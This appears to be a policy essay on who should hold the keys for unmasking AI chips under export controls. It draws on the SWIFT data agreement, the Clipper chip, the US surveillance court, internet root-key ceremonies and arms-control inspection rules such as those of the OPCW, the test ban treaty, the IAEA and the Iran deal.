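Treasury analysts can identify the people behind payments as soon as they have the data. European authorities can request a search but cannot run one, and Europol never has the messages.

Europol can block a new transfer, and any overseer can block a search. SWIFT cannot lawfully refuse an approved order, but it can disrupt access by changing where it stores messages, as it did in 2010. A delay by Europol does little harm to an investigation that relies on older data, but a delay of 16 days could matter much more in a smuggling case.

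The United States and the EU can each compel SWIFT, which has operations in both. American law does not bind Europol, but Washington has some influence over it because Europol wants leads. The Commission appoints an overseer, who needs American agreement and a security clearance, so Washington can reject a candidate it distrusts.

Europol learns which countries and types of message the Treasury wants, and the overseers learn whom the Treasury suspects. Since November 2010, at American request, Europol has classified the documents as secret, which limits what Parliament and the public can check. Bank customers may ask whether the Treasury has respected their data protection rights, but they have no right to learn whether the data included their payments. By the end of 2021, the Treasury had received no such requests through a European data protection authority.

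Either side can end the agreement with six months' notice, or suspend it immediately if the other breaks it. New transfers from Europe would then stop, but the Treasury would keep the messages it already had. It would still have to apply the agreement's safeguards and delete unused messages on schedule, but the agreement does not specify whether the European overseer would stay to check that it did.

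## Courts and independent trustees: the Clipper chip, the US surveillance court and the internet's root key

Europol, which benefited from the searches, approved the Treasury's requests for SWIFT data year after year. A court or volunteers would gain nothing from an approval and might judge requests more strictly. Three American cases show how such a check can work or fail: a plan to divide telephone encryption keys between two government agencies, a secret court that rules on surveillance, and volunteers who help operate the internet's root key.

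### Clipper: two holders, one government

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt telephone calls but let the US government decrypt them for an authorised wiretap. The government split each chip's unique key into two parts, neither of which was any use alone. In February 1994 the attorney general named the agencies that would hold the parts: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the Automated Systems Division of the Treasury.

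Godwin (1994) circulated official questions and answers that explain how investigators would read a drug smuggler's messages. They would first obtain legal authorisation for the wiretap, normally a court order from a judge who had decided it was justified. They would then send certification of that authorisation to the two agencies, which would check the paperwork and release both parts of the key for the investigators to combine.

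This was formally a 2-of-2 scheme, in which either agency could block the release of a key. But both agencies answered to the president, as did the FBI, so a president who wanted a key could have replaced an official who refused to release it. The split would have protected users against a thief or a corrupt employee in one agency, but hardly against the government as a whole. According to NIST, the attorney general, whose department includes the FBI, also issued the procedures for releasing keys. *Alert–Admin. names escrow agents, no compromise on Clipper* (1994), a critical account of the official briefing, reports that the Justice Department saw no need for legislation. A later administration could therefore have changed the key holders or the rules without asking Congress.

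Clipper's key holders would also have released far more than a single opening does, because the two parts of a chip's key could together decrypt anything that chip had encrypted.

NIST told the Senate that a working group was considering organisations outside the Cabinet departments as key holders, and was also examining cooperation with foreign law enforcement. The White House promised to develop other products with industry. At a NIST workshop, two speakers from Trusted Information Systems presented a software version, although replacing a chip with software does not by itself change who holds the keys. By December 1995 the government had drafted general criteria for key holders.

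Foreign buyers had good reason to object to the original choice. Two US agencies would have held the key shares for their Clipper telephones, and their own governments would have held none. US officials planned to allow exports of Clipper but would not comment at the briefing on how other governments would see it. They also kept export restrictions on rival forms of strong encryption, which would have steered foreign customers towards Clipper. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia could object on much the same grounds if the Commerce Department and the Treasury held the opening shares for its AI chips.

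### What the surveillance court's figures show

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is more independent than Clipper's two agencies because its members are federal judges, whom the president cannot dismiss. Congress created it in 1978 to decide whether the government may wiretap or search suspected spies, terrorists and other agents of foreign powers. The court normally hears only the government's side, because a target who knew about the request could stop talking. An investigator who wanted to unmask a smuggler's chip would ask for the same secrecy.

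Critics call the US surveillance court a rubber stamp, and its early record supports them. By the Justice Department's count, the court denied no applications for electronic surveillance before 2003, and that year it denied four out of more than 1,700. The latest approval figures look similar. The Department of Justice (2026) reports that it filed 254 final applications for surveillance or searches in 2025. The court approved all 250 that included electronic surveillance, and modified its orders in eight of those cases.

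The same report gives a second count, by the courts' administrative office, that starts from the government's 257 proposed applications. The government must submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants the court to consider the matter. The judges can then raise concerns, and the government can change or withdraw the application before filing a final version.

| Outcome of proposed applications in 2025 | Number | Share |
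|---|---|---|
| Granted | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |

By this count, 39 per cent of applications were not approved as proposed, whereas the court modified about 3 per cent of the final ones. The two counts differ most for business records. The government made only three such applications, and the court modified all three proposed versions but none of the final ones.

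Congress required the second count in 2015. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* must also name any outside adviser the judges appointed. There is some evidence that judges were already changing applications before then. In 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told Congress that 24.4 per cent of the matters submitted over three months had changed substantively after the court's questions or decisions.

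As with Europol, a high approval rate alone does not show that review is lax. The second count does not prove that review is strict either, because a modification might remove a target or merely change a reporting date, and the figures do not separate the two. They do show that the judges intervene regularly, and that a count of formal refusals leaves out most of what they do.

### What a judge may not hear

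A judge who hears only one side has trouble noticing what that side leaves out. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The surveillance court had approved all four applications, and reading them more closely might not have helped, because they omitted some of the relevant facts.

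A judge deciding whether to unmask a chip would have better evidence in one respect, because an expert working for the court could check the attestation and its timing data independently. The government's explanation of them would be harder to check. For example, the government might not mention that a damaged cable had delayed replies from the whole region that day. A lawyer with a security clearance, appointed to argue for the absent owner, could ask about such things without alerting the owner.

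The court would also need a rule for large requests. Two of the three final applications for business records in 2025 did not identify an individual, an account or a personal device. A request to unmask 9,600 chips at one data centre would be similarly broad. A judge might reasonably require the regulator to ask the owner first which chips were missing.

The FBI can bypass the court for certain records by issuing a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval. In 2025 it made 7,680 such requests for subscriber information alone, concerning 1,690 people. Subscriber information shows who is behind a phone number or account, so it is probably the closest American equivalent to the name of a chip's buyer. Lawmakers used to this system may see no need for a judge when Commerce wants to identify a chip.

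### Holding a share or authorising its use

A court can take part in an opening by authorising other holders to use their shares, as with Clipper, or by holding a share itself.

If the court only authorises openings and holds no share of the key, the key holders can unmask a chip without it. Holders who wanted to help the government could act without an order, and holders who received a misleading certification might do so in good faith. If every opening requires a share held by the court, nobody can bypass the judges. But court staff would then have to guard that share, and losing it would stop all openings. Giving the court one of three shares, any two of which are enough, would avoid that risk, but the other two holders could then unmask a chip without a judge.

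Designers could also make each holder's device produce a partial decryption only after checking a judge's digital signature on an order for that particular attestation. The court would have to protect only its signing key, which it could replace. However, anyone who controlled the software on enough of the devices could remove the check.

In either role, a court's power to compel ends at the border. An American judge can give orders to Nvidia or to a foreign company with operations in the United States, but a trustee in Chile with no American ties can ignore such an order unless a Chilean court enforces it. This protects chip owners from a single government that wants to compel every trustee to provide its share, but it can also leave a justified investigation with too few shares. Foreign owners may also find little reassurance in an American judge, who applies American law and need not give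 the host state a hearing.

### The key to the internet's naming system

Trustees who live under different governments could avoid Clipper's main weakness. The best-documented example protects the Domain Name System, which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered the system's answer in transit. Each signature depends on a key higher up, in a chain that ends at a single key, the root key signing key.

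Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the American non-profit organisation ICANN, operates this key. PTI uses it only to sign a short list of other keys, with which the American company Verisign signs the top level of the naming system. According to PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), using the key takes at least seven people in four kinds of role. They meet for a ceremony:

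1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness, who work for the operator, enter the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers, also from the operator's side, open the safes that contain the signing device and a set of deposit boxes.
3. At least three of seven outside volunteers, called crypto officers, unlock their boxes. Each officer has a key to one box, but it opens only in combination with the administrator's guard key, as IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* explains. (IANA is the name under which PTI does this work.)
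4. The officers take smart cards from the boxes and use them to activate the device.
5. The device signs the list of keys, while the operator streams the ceremony online.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the same PIN, 11223344, for all the cards, so the security comes from the locks and the witnesses.

Another seven volunteers around the world, called recovery key share holders, keep smart cards themselves. If every signing device failed, any five of these volunteers could restore the key from an encrypted backup. The operator keeps that backup, and the volunteers could do nothing without it.

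The thresholds are therefore 3 of 7 for signing and 5 of 7 for recovery. Blocking a signing is harder than the first threshold suggests, because PTI keeps copies of the key at two sites, each with its own seven officers. Three officers at one site are enough to sign, so five would have to refuse at each site, or ten of the fourteen, to block it. The August 2026 ceremony took place in El Segundo, California (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026)), and the November one in Culpeper, Virginia (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026)).

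PTI has just replaced the root key for the second time since 2010. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* records that the new key, generated in April 2024, began signing on 11 October 2026, and that the operator will revoke the old one on 11 January 2027. ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned but it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). PTI had published the new key 21 months before using it, which gave computers time to learn it. Replacing a trustee is much easier and takes a single ceremony. The same would probably be true of a chip scheme, where new holders could take over shares quickly but every chip would need an update before it could encrypt its identity to a new opening key.

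### Volunteers from many countries, equipment in one

The 14 crypto officers live in 13 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka, and only one lives in the United States, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. The seven officers at each site each live in a different country, so no government could assemble three of them at one site by pressuring only its own residents. Of the seven recovery holders, two live in the United States and one in China.

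But the crypto officers' smart cards stay in the operator's buildings, along with everything else the signing device requires. Anyone who controlled a building could drill open the boxes that hold the cards. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) tells staff to drill the boxes, and to film it, if the officers cannot attend and the current signatures are about to expire. If neither site is accessible, staff can generate a temporary key elsewhere.

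The US government could therefore get around the foreign officers if it had the legal power to make PTI, which is based in Los Angeles, drill the boxes. It could also keep officers away, since IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* tells them to maintain valid travel documents, including a US entry visa if they need one. There appears to be no public evidence that it has done either. Drilling would still be hard to hide, because the officers would find the damaged box at the next ceremony. PTI could then replace the root key, but if the same thing happened with a chip, the investigator would already know the chip's identity.

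PTI calculates that, if 5 per cent of its trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to misuse the key would be below one in a million. The calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's. If all the staff followed one improper order from their employer, only the crypto officers could prevent misuse, and at the same 5 per cent rate the chance that at least three of the seven were dishonest is about 1 in 270. If the staff also drilled open the boxes, they would not need any dishonest officers.

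A different design could have avoided this dependence on one operator. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram on the US Commerce Department's website in 2008, divided the root key into shares held by two or more separate organisations. Holders of opening shares could work the same way, each computing its partial decryptions on its own device in its own country. Nobody would need a visa, and the state where the investigator works could not seize all the equipment.

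### When the trustees could not travel

The pandemic tested the root key's trustees in 2020. ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* describes a graduated plan that began with the fullest possible attendance. Later options included collecting three officers' keys in advance or drilling open their boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the model. Davies (2020), the head of IANA, replied in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that confidence should not depend solely on the officers, because anyone can watch the ceremonies and outside auditors examine them.

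Kühne (2020) reports that four officers transferred their credentials to IANA staff, who acted as their surrogates. The officers took part remotely. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020), different staff members kept the transferred items. The ceremony also produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

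This was a sensible response to an emergency, and auditors have found no exceptions in 16 consecutive audits of the root key, the latest reported by IANA (2026). But the operator revised its rules, and its own staff then supplied the part of the threshold meant for outsiders. A chip scheme could forbid anyone from standing in for the outside trustees, since a delay in unmasking a chip does far less damage than a naming system whose signatures have expired.

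### Choosing, paying and protecting trustees

IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* lists integrity, an understanding of the naming system and, across the whole group, geographic diversity. It excludes anyone from PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Volunteers submit a statement of interest, and the operator selects from these when a place opens. The work is unpaid, but volunteers can ask for airfare, accommodation and a stipend.

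The operator may dismiss a crypto officer who attends no ceremony in a year, and may retire one who has served more than five years. Recovery holders have no term limit, and three have served since 2010.

These rules suit people who witness a routine procedure, but they would be too weak for trustees who might have to refuse a powerful government, because an operator that picks the trustees can also remove those it finds difficult. The criteria include no promise of legal help for a trustee whose own government demands a credential, and a government can use the published list of names to find whom to approach.

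Trustees for AI chips would need fixed terms, a fund for their lawyers, and an outside panel with the sole power to remove them. They would probably need pay too, since they could have to unmask chips far more often than root key ceremonies are held. But if Nvidia or the Commerce Department paid them directly, they would depend on a body whose requests they might have to refuse.

### How trustees would judge a contested request

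Root key officers almost never have a reason to refuse. At an ordinary ceremony they help to sign the keys for the next quarter, and without those signatures many computers would eventually stop accepting answers from the naming system. Trustees who refused an opening would keep the owner anonymous but deprive an investigator of a lead. They would have to weigh these interests each time, often within days. Sixteen years of ceremonies are good evidence that volunteers in many countries can look after credentials and cooperate reliably, but very little evidence of how they would settle a dispute.

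A written standard would help. It might, for example, let trustees approve an opening only if the timing data ruled out the approved site and a second check gave the same result. But some requests would rely on secret intelligence, and a volunteer in Zimbabwe is unlikely to receive an American security clearance. The trustee would then have to trust the investigator's summary or refuse the request.

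For export controls, it may be better to split the two tasks between a judge and the trustees. The judge would decide whether the evidence justified opening an attestation. The trustees would check that the order was genuine and covered that attestation, and would publish the number of openings each year. Root key officers already do something close to this. Clipper's agencies would have checked similar paperwork, but the trustees would not work for the government that wanted access, and could safely refuse a request without an order. Trustees outside the United States would have to agree in advance to honour an American judge's order. Rival states under a treaty would be unlikely to accept each other's judges in this role.

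### The five questions applied to courts and trustees

A court that only authorises openings cannot open anything itself. A court or trustee that holds one share of the key needs the other holders' help, unless one share is enough. Everyone still depends on the keeper of the sales record to name the buyer.

A court can block an unmasking by denying the request or by asking questions until the smuggler has moved the chips. Trustees can block one by withholding enough key shares, unless someone else has the equipment to proceed without them. PTI expects to hold emergency ceremonies 48 to 72 hours after announcing them. Trustees could respond faster from their own devices.

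The president cannot order a federal judge to approve a request, but Congress can change the law the judge applies. Trustees are subject to the laws of the countries where they live, so adding a second trustee in the same country helps little.

The surveillance court keeps individual cases secret, and the public sees only yearly totals. Trustees in several countries would create more opportunities for leaks. If a judge had already reviewed the evidence, the trustees would need to see only the judge's order and the encrypted identity, not the name of the suspected company. The decryption could not be public, as root key ceremonies are, so outside auditors would have to inspect the records afterwards.

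A court continues after its judges retire, although the legislature can abolish it. Individual trustees are easier to lose. PTI keeps 12 people in reserve, asks departing trustees to hand over their credentials at a final ceremony, and requires recovery holders to prove every year that they still have their cards. With a 5-of-7 threshold, losing three cards would make recovery impossible, so a chip scheme with the same threshold would have to replace missing trustees before losing a third.

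## An international agency as holder: who can order an arms control inspection

American and Chinese courts have no authority in each other's countries. Rival states that agree to check on each other have often given the work to an agency they all belong to. No such agency has held the key to a chip's identity, but several can ask to inspect places that a government would rather keep closed. Their treaties therefore had to specify who may order such an inspection and how many members it takes to stop one.

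### Chemical weapons: an inspection unless three quarters object

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned these weapons since 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that members comply. Any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The Convention's Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out the procedure:

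1. The requesting state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and to its Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. It must include the information that made it suspicious.
2. The director-general checks that the request is complete, and preparations begin.
3. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, and three quarters of all its members must agree.
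4. The director-general informs the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country.
5. The team inspects the site, and its report goes to every member state.

Blocking an inspection takes three quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31 votes. The requesting and inspected states may not take part in the decision, so if both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to vote to block within half a day. The inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them vote against blocking it, abstain or fail to answer in time.

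Once the inspectors arrive, the inspected state can still shield sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, and it can propose other ways to show that it has complied. A chip treaty could perhaps offer similar protection by first revealing only whether a chip is on the state's declared list, and revealing the chip's identity only if it is not listed. That would take more complex cryptography than an ordinary opening.

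### The nuclear test ban: 30 votes in favour

Under the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which would ban all nuclear explosions, any member can also request an inspection. But the inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members vote for it within 96 hours of the request. The suspected state learns of the request within six hours and has up to 72 hours to explain itself. If the Council approves, the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

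The requesting and inspected states can join the Council's discussion but cannot vote. If both are members, 30 of the other 49 have to vote yes, so 20 can block the inspection by abstaining. The 30-vote threshold was a compromise reached after China objected to a simple majority. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes how the five recognised nuclear powers were making deals with each other on verification in 1996, while states without nuclear weapons had little influence left except over the preamble.

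Barring the accuser and the suspected state from the vote hurts the accuser under the test ban treaty and the suspected state under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The test ban treaty requires yes votes for an inspection, and a suspected state would never vote to inspect itself, so only the accuser loses a vote it would have used. Under the Convention, the Council votes on whether to stop the inspection, so only the suspected state loses a useful vote. An opening share works like a yes vote under the test ban treaty, so excluding a suspected state from the discussion makes no difference unless the other holders have enough shares to unmask the chip without it.

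Once an inspection under the test ban treaty is under way, the inspectors report within 25 days and continue unless a majority of the Council votes to stop them. Drilling and extending the inspection beyond 60 days each require a separate majority vote. A chip treaty could likewise require one vote to unmask a single chip and another to unmask all 9,600 at a data centre.

Nobody has used these rules, because the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

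### Nuclear safeguards: a request that a state can refuse

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects nuclear sites in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the model for the agency's agreements with these states. Routine inspections cover nuclear material a state has declared. If the IAEA finds the state's information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which may include places the state has not declared.

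The IAEA needs the state's agreement to enter such a place. If the state refuses, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay. If the state still refuses, the Board can report to the UN Security Council that the IAEA cannot verify what has happened to the material. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

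The IAEA followed this procedure with North Korea in 1993. Its analysis of plutonium samples did not match what the country had declared, and in February it asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced the following month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which its safeguards agreement depended. The IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council, which urged it to reconsider. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

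The agency had noticed the discrepancy, and its Board supported it, but neither could get inspectors into the two sites. In a 1995 paper, the IAEA listed the North Korean case and the discovery of secret nuclear work in Iraq among its reasons for seeking better ways to find undeclared activities.

The IAEA has rarely used special inspections since then. Heinonen (2010), who had recently left the IAEA as its head of safeguards, complained in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* that the agency was reluctant to use them even when circumstances "cry out for one". He thought this reluctance put the agency's authority and credibility in question. The agency did not request a special inspection in Syria, perhaps because being publicly refused a second time would have damaged its authority even more.

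### The Iran deal: five votes of eight

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the agreement that July in *Resolution 2231*. The other parties to the agreement wanted a firmer rule for inspecting suspicious places that Iran had not declared, and the text includes a timetable.

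| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| No deadline | The IAEA tells Iran why it is concerned and asks for an explanation |
| 0 | If the explanation is inadequate, the IAEA requests access in writing and gives its reasons |
| 14 | Iran and the IAEA agree on access or on another way to resolve the concern |
| 21 | If they cannot agree, a Joint Commission of the eight parties decides what Iran must do, by consensus or by at least five votes |
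| 24 | Iran does it |

The 24 days start with the request for access, so Iran would have had more warning than that. The commission's role was to "advise on the necessary means" to resolve the concern, which could have been something less than a visit. The National Iranian American Council (NIAC), an advocacy group, called the commission's decisions binding and wrote that no other international instrument let the IAEA force access similarly. Under the text, Iran "would implement" what the commission decided, but if Iran had refused, the other parties could only have restored sanctions.

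Twenty-four days may be enough to clear out a workshop, though probably not to remove every trace of uranium. The same delay would do less harm when unmasking a chip. The suspected chip could leave the building overnight, but the attestation it had already signed would still be on file, and the holders could use it to identify the chip.

### How the votes added up

*Annex IV* of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the Iran nuclear deal, gave each of the eight parties one vote, and Iran could vote on access to its own sites. Access required five votes, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could send inspectors in over the objections of Iran, Russia and China.

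Any four members could block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining, so if Iran, Russia and China all objected, any one of the other five could stop it. Those five were also not fully independent of each other. The EU's foreign policy chief cast the EU's vote and answered to its member governments, including France and Germany, so if either had doubts, the EU might well have hesitated too.

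Only the IAEA could request access, so even all five together could not start the process. INSS, an Israeli security think tank, concluded that a government wanting an inspection would need leverage over the IAEA, Iran and the other powers, since "any one of them can torpedo the process".

Then in May 2018 the United States withdrew from the deal. The rule still required five affirmative votes, and it had no quorum.

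| | Before May 2018 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 8 | 7 |
| Votes needed for access | 5 | 5 |
| Votes of the United States and Europeans | 5 | 4 |
| Refusals needed to block | 4 | 3 |
| Could Iran, Russia and China block together? | No | Yes |

When the United States left, Iran, Russia and China gained a joint veto. The four European parties now needed a vote from Russia, China or Iran itself, and Russia or China could have asked for something in return. Scaling the threshold to the seven remaining parties would still have required five votes, because five eighths of seven is 4.4. A simple majority would have required only four, so the Europeans could have decided alone.

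It isn't known how much this mattered in practice, because the commission's work was confidential and no vote on access appears to have become public. But a state's departure changes which of the remaining states can open or block access, so the designers of a chip treaty could test every likely departure before choosing a voting threshold.

### What became of the deal

Resolution 2231 had a different rule for sanctions. If one of the states still in the deal complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto that vote, so a single accuser with a veto could bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. The Europeans could no longer win a vote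 on access without help, but they could still restore sanctions because these returned by default if the Council could not agree.

Sanctions did not bring access, however. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have not visited the bombed sites since. They have also been unable to check Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors should normally verify such material every month. The IAEA last put the stockpile at 440.9 kg, which its director-general has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, because its inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began.

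On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association expects the Council to take no action, because Russia and China voted against the resolution and both have a veto. At another Board meeting in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, a power plant that the strikes had not damaged.

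Iran says it will not discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. A government that expects air strikes has a real reason not to tell inspectors where its uranium is, though the threat may be partly a pretext, since Iran also has an obvious interest in hiding the uranium. Openings at military data centres could raise the same fear of attack.

### Why states rarely use these rights

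No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Sudan is a current example of what states do instead. The Washington Post reported, citing videos, documents and text messages, that the Sudanese authorities had secretly stockpiled chlorine weapons. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states in November 2026 that some of them had asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX, and that the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help in investigating. Article IX gives a state ten days to answer such a request, and no inspector has to enter the country.

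Governments may fear that if they demand an inspection, the other state will retaliate by demanding one at a site they would rather not show. Under a chip treaty, China might respond to one American request by asking to unmask chips in several American military data centres. A 1998 law lets the US president refuse an inspection of any American facility on national security grounds. Annual quotas can make an inspection seem less like an accusation. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and both used them routinely for years.

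A request can also expose intelligence sources. Under Article IX, it has to include the information behind the accuser's suspicion, and it goes to the accused state. If the information came from a spy or a tapped telephone, the accused state may be able to work out the source. Dallafior has appealed to states with information about Sudan to share it with the OPCW, which suggests that some may be holding it back.

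The test ban treaty offers a partial remedy. Its worldwide monitoring stations send data to the treaty organisation, which shares them with every member. An accuser can rely on those data alone or combine them with its own intelligence. A chip treaty could do the same with landmark servers whose results all parties can see. All parties would then already have the evidence of a suspicious attestation, so a request to open it would not expose a spy. This would not work for chips that never respond, which are often the ones a state most wants to hide.

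An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and helps the accused. The OPCW's Council then reviews whether the request for inspection was abusive and, if it was, whether the accuser should pay some of the costs.

The right to challenge may deter violations without anyone using it. Nobody can observe how many states would have cheated without the rule. But it deters only if potential violators believe that somebody would use it, and nearly 30 years without a request must weaken that belief.

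States might request openings more readily than inspections. An opening needs no visas or aircraft, and it could remain secret if it finds nothing wrong. It also does not require the inspected state's cooperation at the time. North Korea and Iran could keep inspectors out, but neither could stop an opening if the other holders had enough shares and the attestation was already on file. An agency that holds a share therefore has a power that the IAEA has never had, which is also a reason for states to hesitate to grant it.

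### Legitimacy and expertise

An international agency has a better claim to neutrality than any national holder. Under the test ban treaty, for example, the agency's staff may not seek or accept instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. The member states choose a director-general, who can serve at most two four-year terms. Chinese and American officials would each have more reason to trust such a body than an agency of the other's government, such as the US Commerce Department.

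But states tend to question an agency's neutrality when it decides against them. Iran, Russia and China said in September 2026 that reporting Iran to the Security Council risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2026) reported Iran's complaint that the IAEA faced a credibility crisis because it had not responded to the attacks on sites under its safeguards. The complaint is self-serving, but other states may share the concern that an agency with the power to report their violations could not protect them if they cooperated.

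An agency can also build expertise that a court or a group of volunteers would lack. Its staff could check timing data, know how often innocent faults occur, and notice when a request resembles one they had refused before. They would also need to examine sales records, which states and companies want to keep confidential. The IAEA's model agreement has a useful precedent. If a state regards a nuclear facility's design as especially sensitive, inspectors can study the documents on the state's premises and leave them there.

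The IAEA also relies on each state to account for its own nuclear material, then checks those accounts with independent measurements. Under a chip treaty, each state could similarly declare its chips, and the agency could check the chips it unmasks against the declaration. A genuine chip missing from the declaration would be evidence of a violation even if nobody knew who had bought it.

### Money, staff and leaks

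Member states fund these agencies and can stop paying. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions, as Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The OPCW may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. Koblentz (2026) writes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has also halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

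Neither article shows that Washington was trying to influence a particular inspection, but a large contributor could withhold its dues for that purpose. An agency with too little money might still hold its opening share but have nobody to check the evidence or guard the equipment. A chip treaty could reduce this risk by collecting several years of contributions in advance or by charging a small fee on each chip sold.

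An agency's staff are citizens of member states, and many will later return to jobs there. Instructing them not to obey their governments cannot remove every loyalty or fear. Inspected states also have some influence over who inspects them. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state can object to an inspector, and the agency must then propose another. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran would generally accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which excluded Americans. Similar rules could make an agency's chip investigators acceptable to a rival, but a state that kept objecting could prevent the agency from using its best people.

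Leaks are harder to prevent. The model agreement forbids the IAEA to pass on what it learns, except to staff who need the information and to its Board, which consists of 35 governments. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA circulated a confidential report on Iran to its member states, and the Associated Press published details the same day. The United States had also recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran told the IAEA that it was concerned about confidentiality. If an agency sent the identity of every unmasked chip to 35 governments, few would stay secret. It could instead report only whether the chip was on the state's declared list.

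### Slow boards, and when an agency should use its share

Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025, but the IAEA's Board took a year to find that this violated Iran's safeguards obligations. At that meeting, in June 2026, the Board demanded access but did not report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). It reported Iran three months later. Board members may have wanted to leave room for diplomacy, and a faster vote would probably not have changed Iran's decision. But a body that meets once a quarter is too slow for an investigator with a fresh lead.

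A treaty can set a faster pace, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. An agency with an opening share could follow the convention's rule. Any member could request an opening, and the director-general would use the share unless three quarters of the council objected within 12 hours. A few allies of the suspected state could then not block the agency. But unlike an inspection, which can be stopped halfway, an opening cannot be undone, so the council could prevent a mistake or an abuse only within those 12 hours.

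The test ban rule would protect chip owners better, because at least 30 governments would have to support each opening. But it would also make every opening a diplomatic event, and small states might abstain rather than offend the United States or China. The agency's technical staff could handle the clearest cases without a vote, such as when two attestations show the same chip key in two countries. The council would then vote only on requests that depended on secret intelligence or covered many chips.

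### The five questions applied to an international agency

An agency that held one of several shares could not open an attestation alone. If it held the only share, it could open any attestation, and whoever controlled its director-general or council would control the unmasking of chips worldwide. The agency would still need either the state's declaration or the chipmaker's sales record to interpret the result.

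Several parties could block an agency's decision. Under the test ban rule, 20 abstentions would be enough. A cautious director-general could decline to make a request, as happened with Syria. The inspected state can refuse access to a site, and could disconnect chips before the chips sign anything. An agency without the money to process requests could block openings by accident.

No single government can lawfully order an international agency to use its share. These agencies have legal immunities that companies and private trustees lack, and their staff have similar protection while they do their work. Governments can still put pressure on an agency through its budget, its appointments and the careers of its staff. The country where the agency keeps its equipment could also cut off the electricity or network connection, so a chip agency might want equipment in more than one country.

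Many people would learn of an unmasking if the agency followed present practice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the final report of a challenge inspection goes to every member. Under the test ban treaty, every member would learn of an inspection request within 24 hours. Keeping a chip's identity among a few technical staff would protect its owner better, but member governments would then have to trust findings they could not check.

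The agency would probably survive if any one state left, but its authority over that state might not. If a state left a chip treaty, as North Korea said it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency could still use its share on attestations it had already collected, but the state could stop its chips from producing new ones. If the state also held a share, its departure could give some of the remaining states an unintended veto, as the American withdrawal did in the Iran deal.

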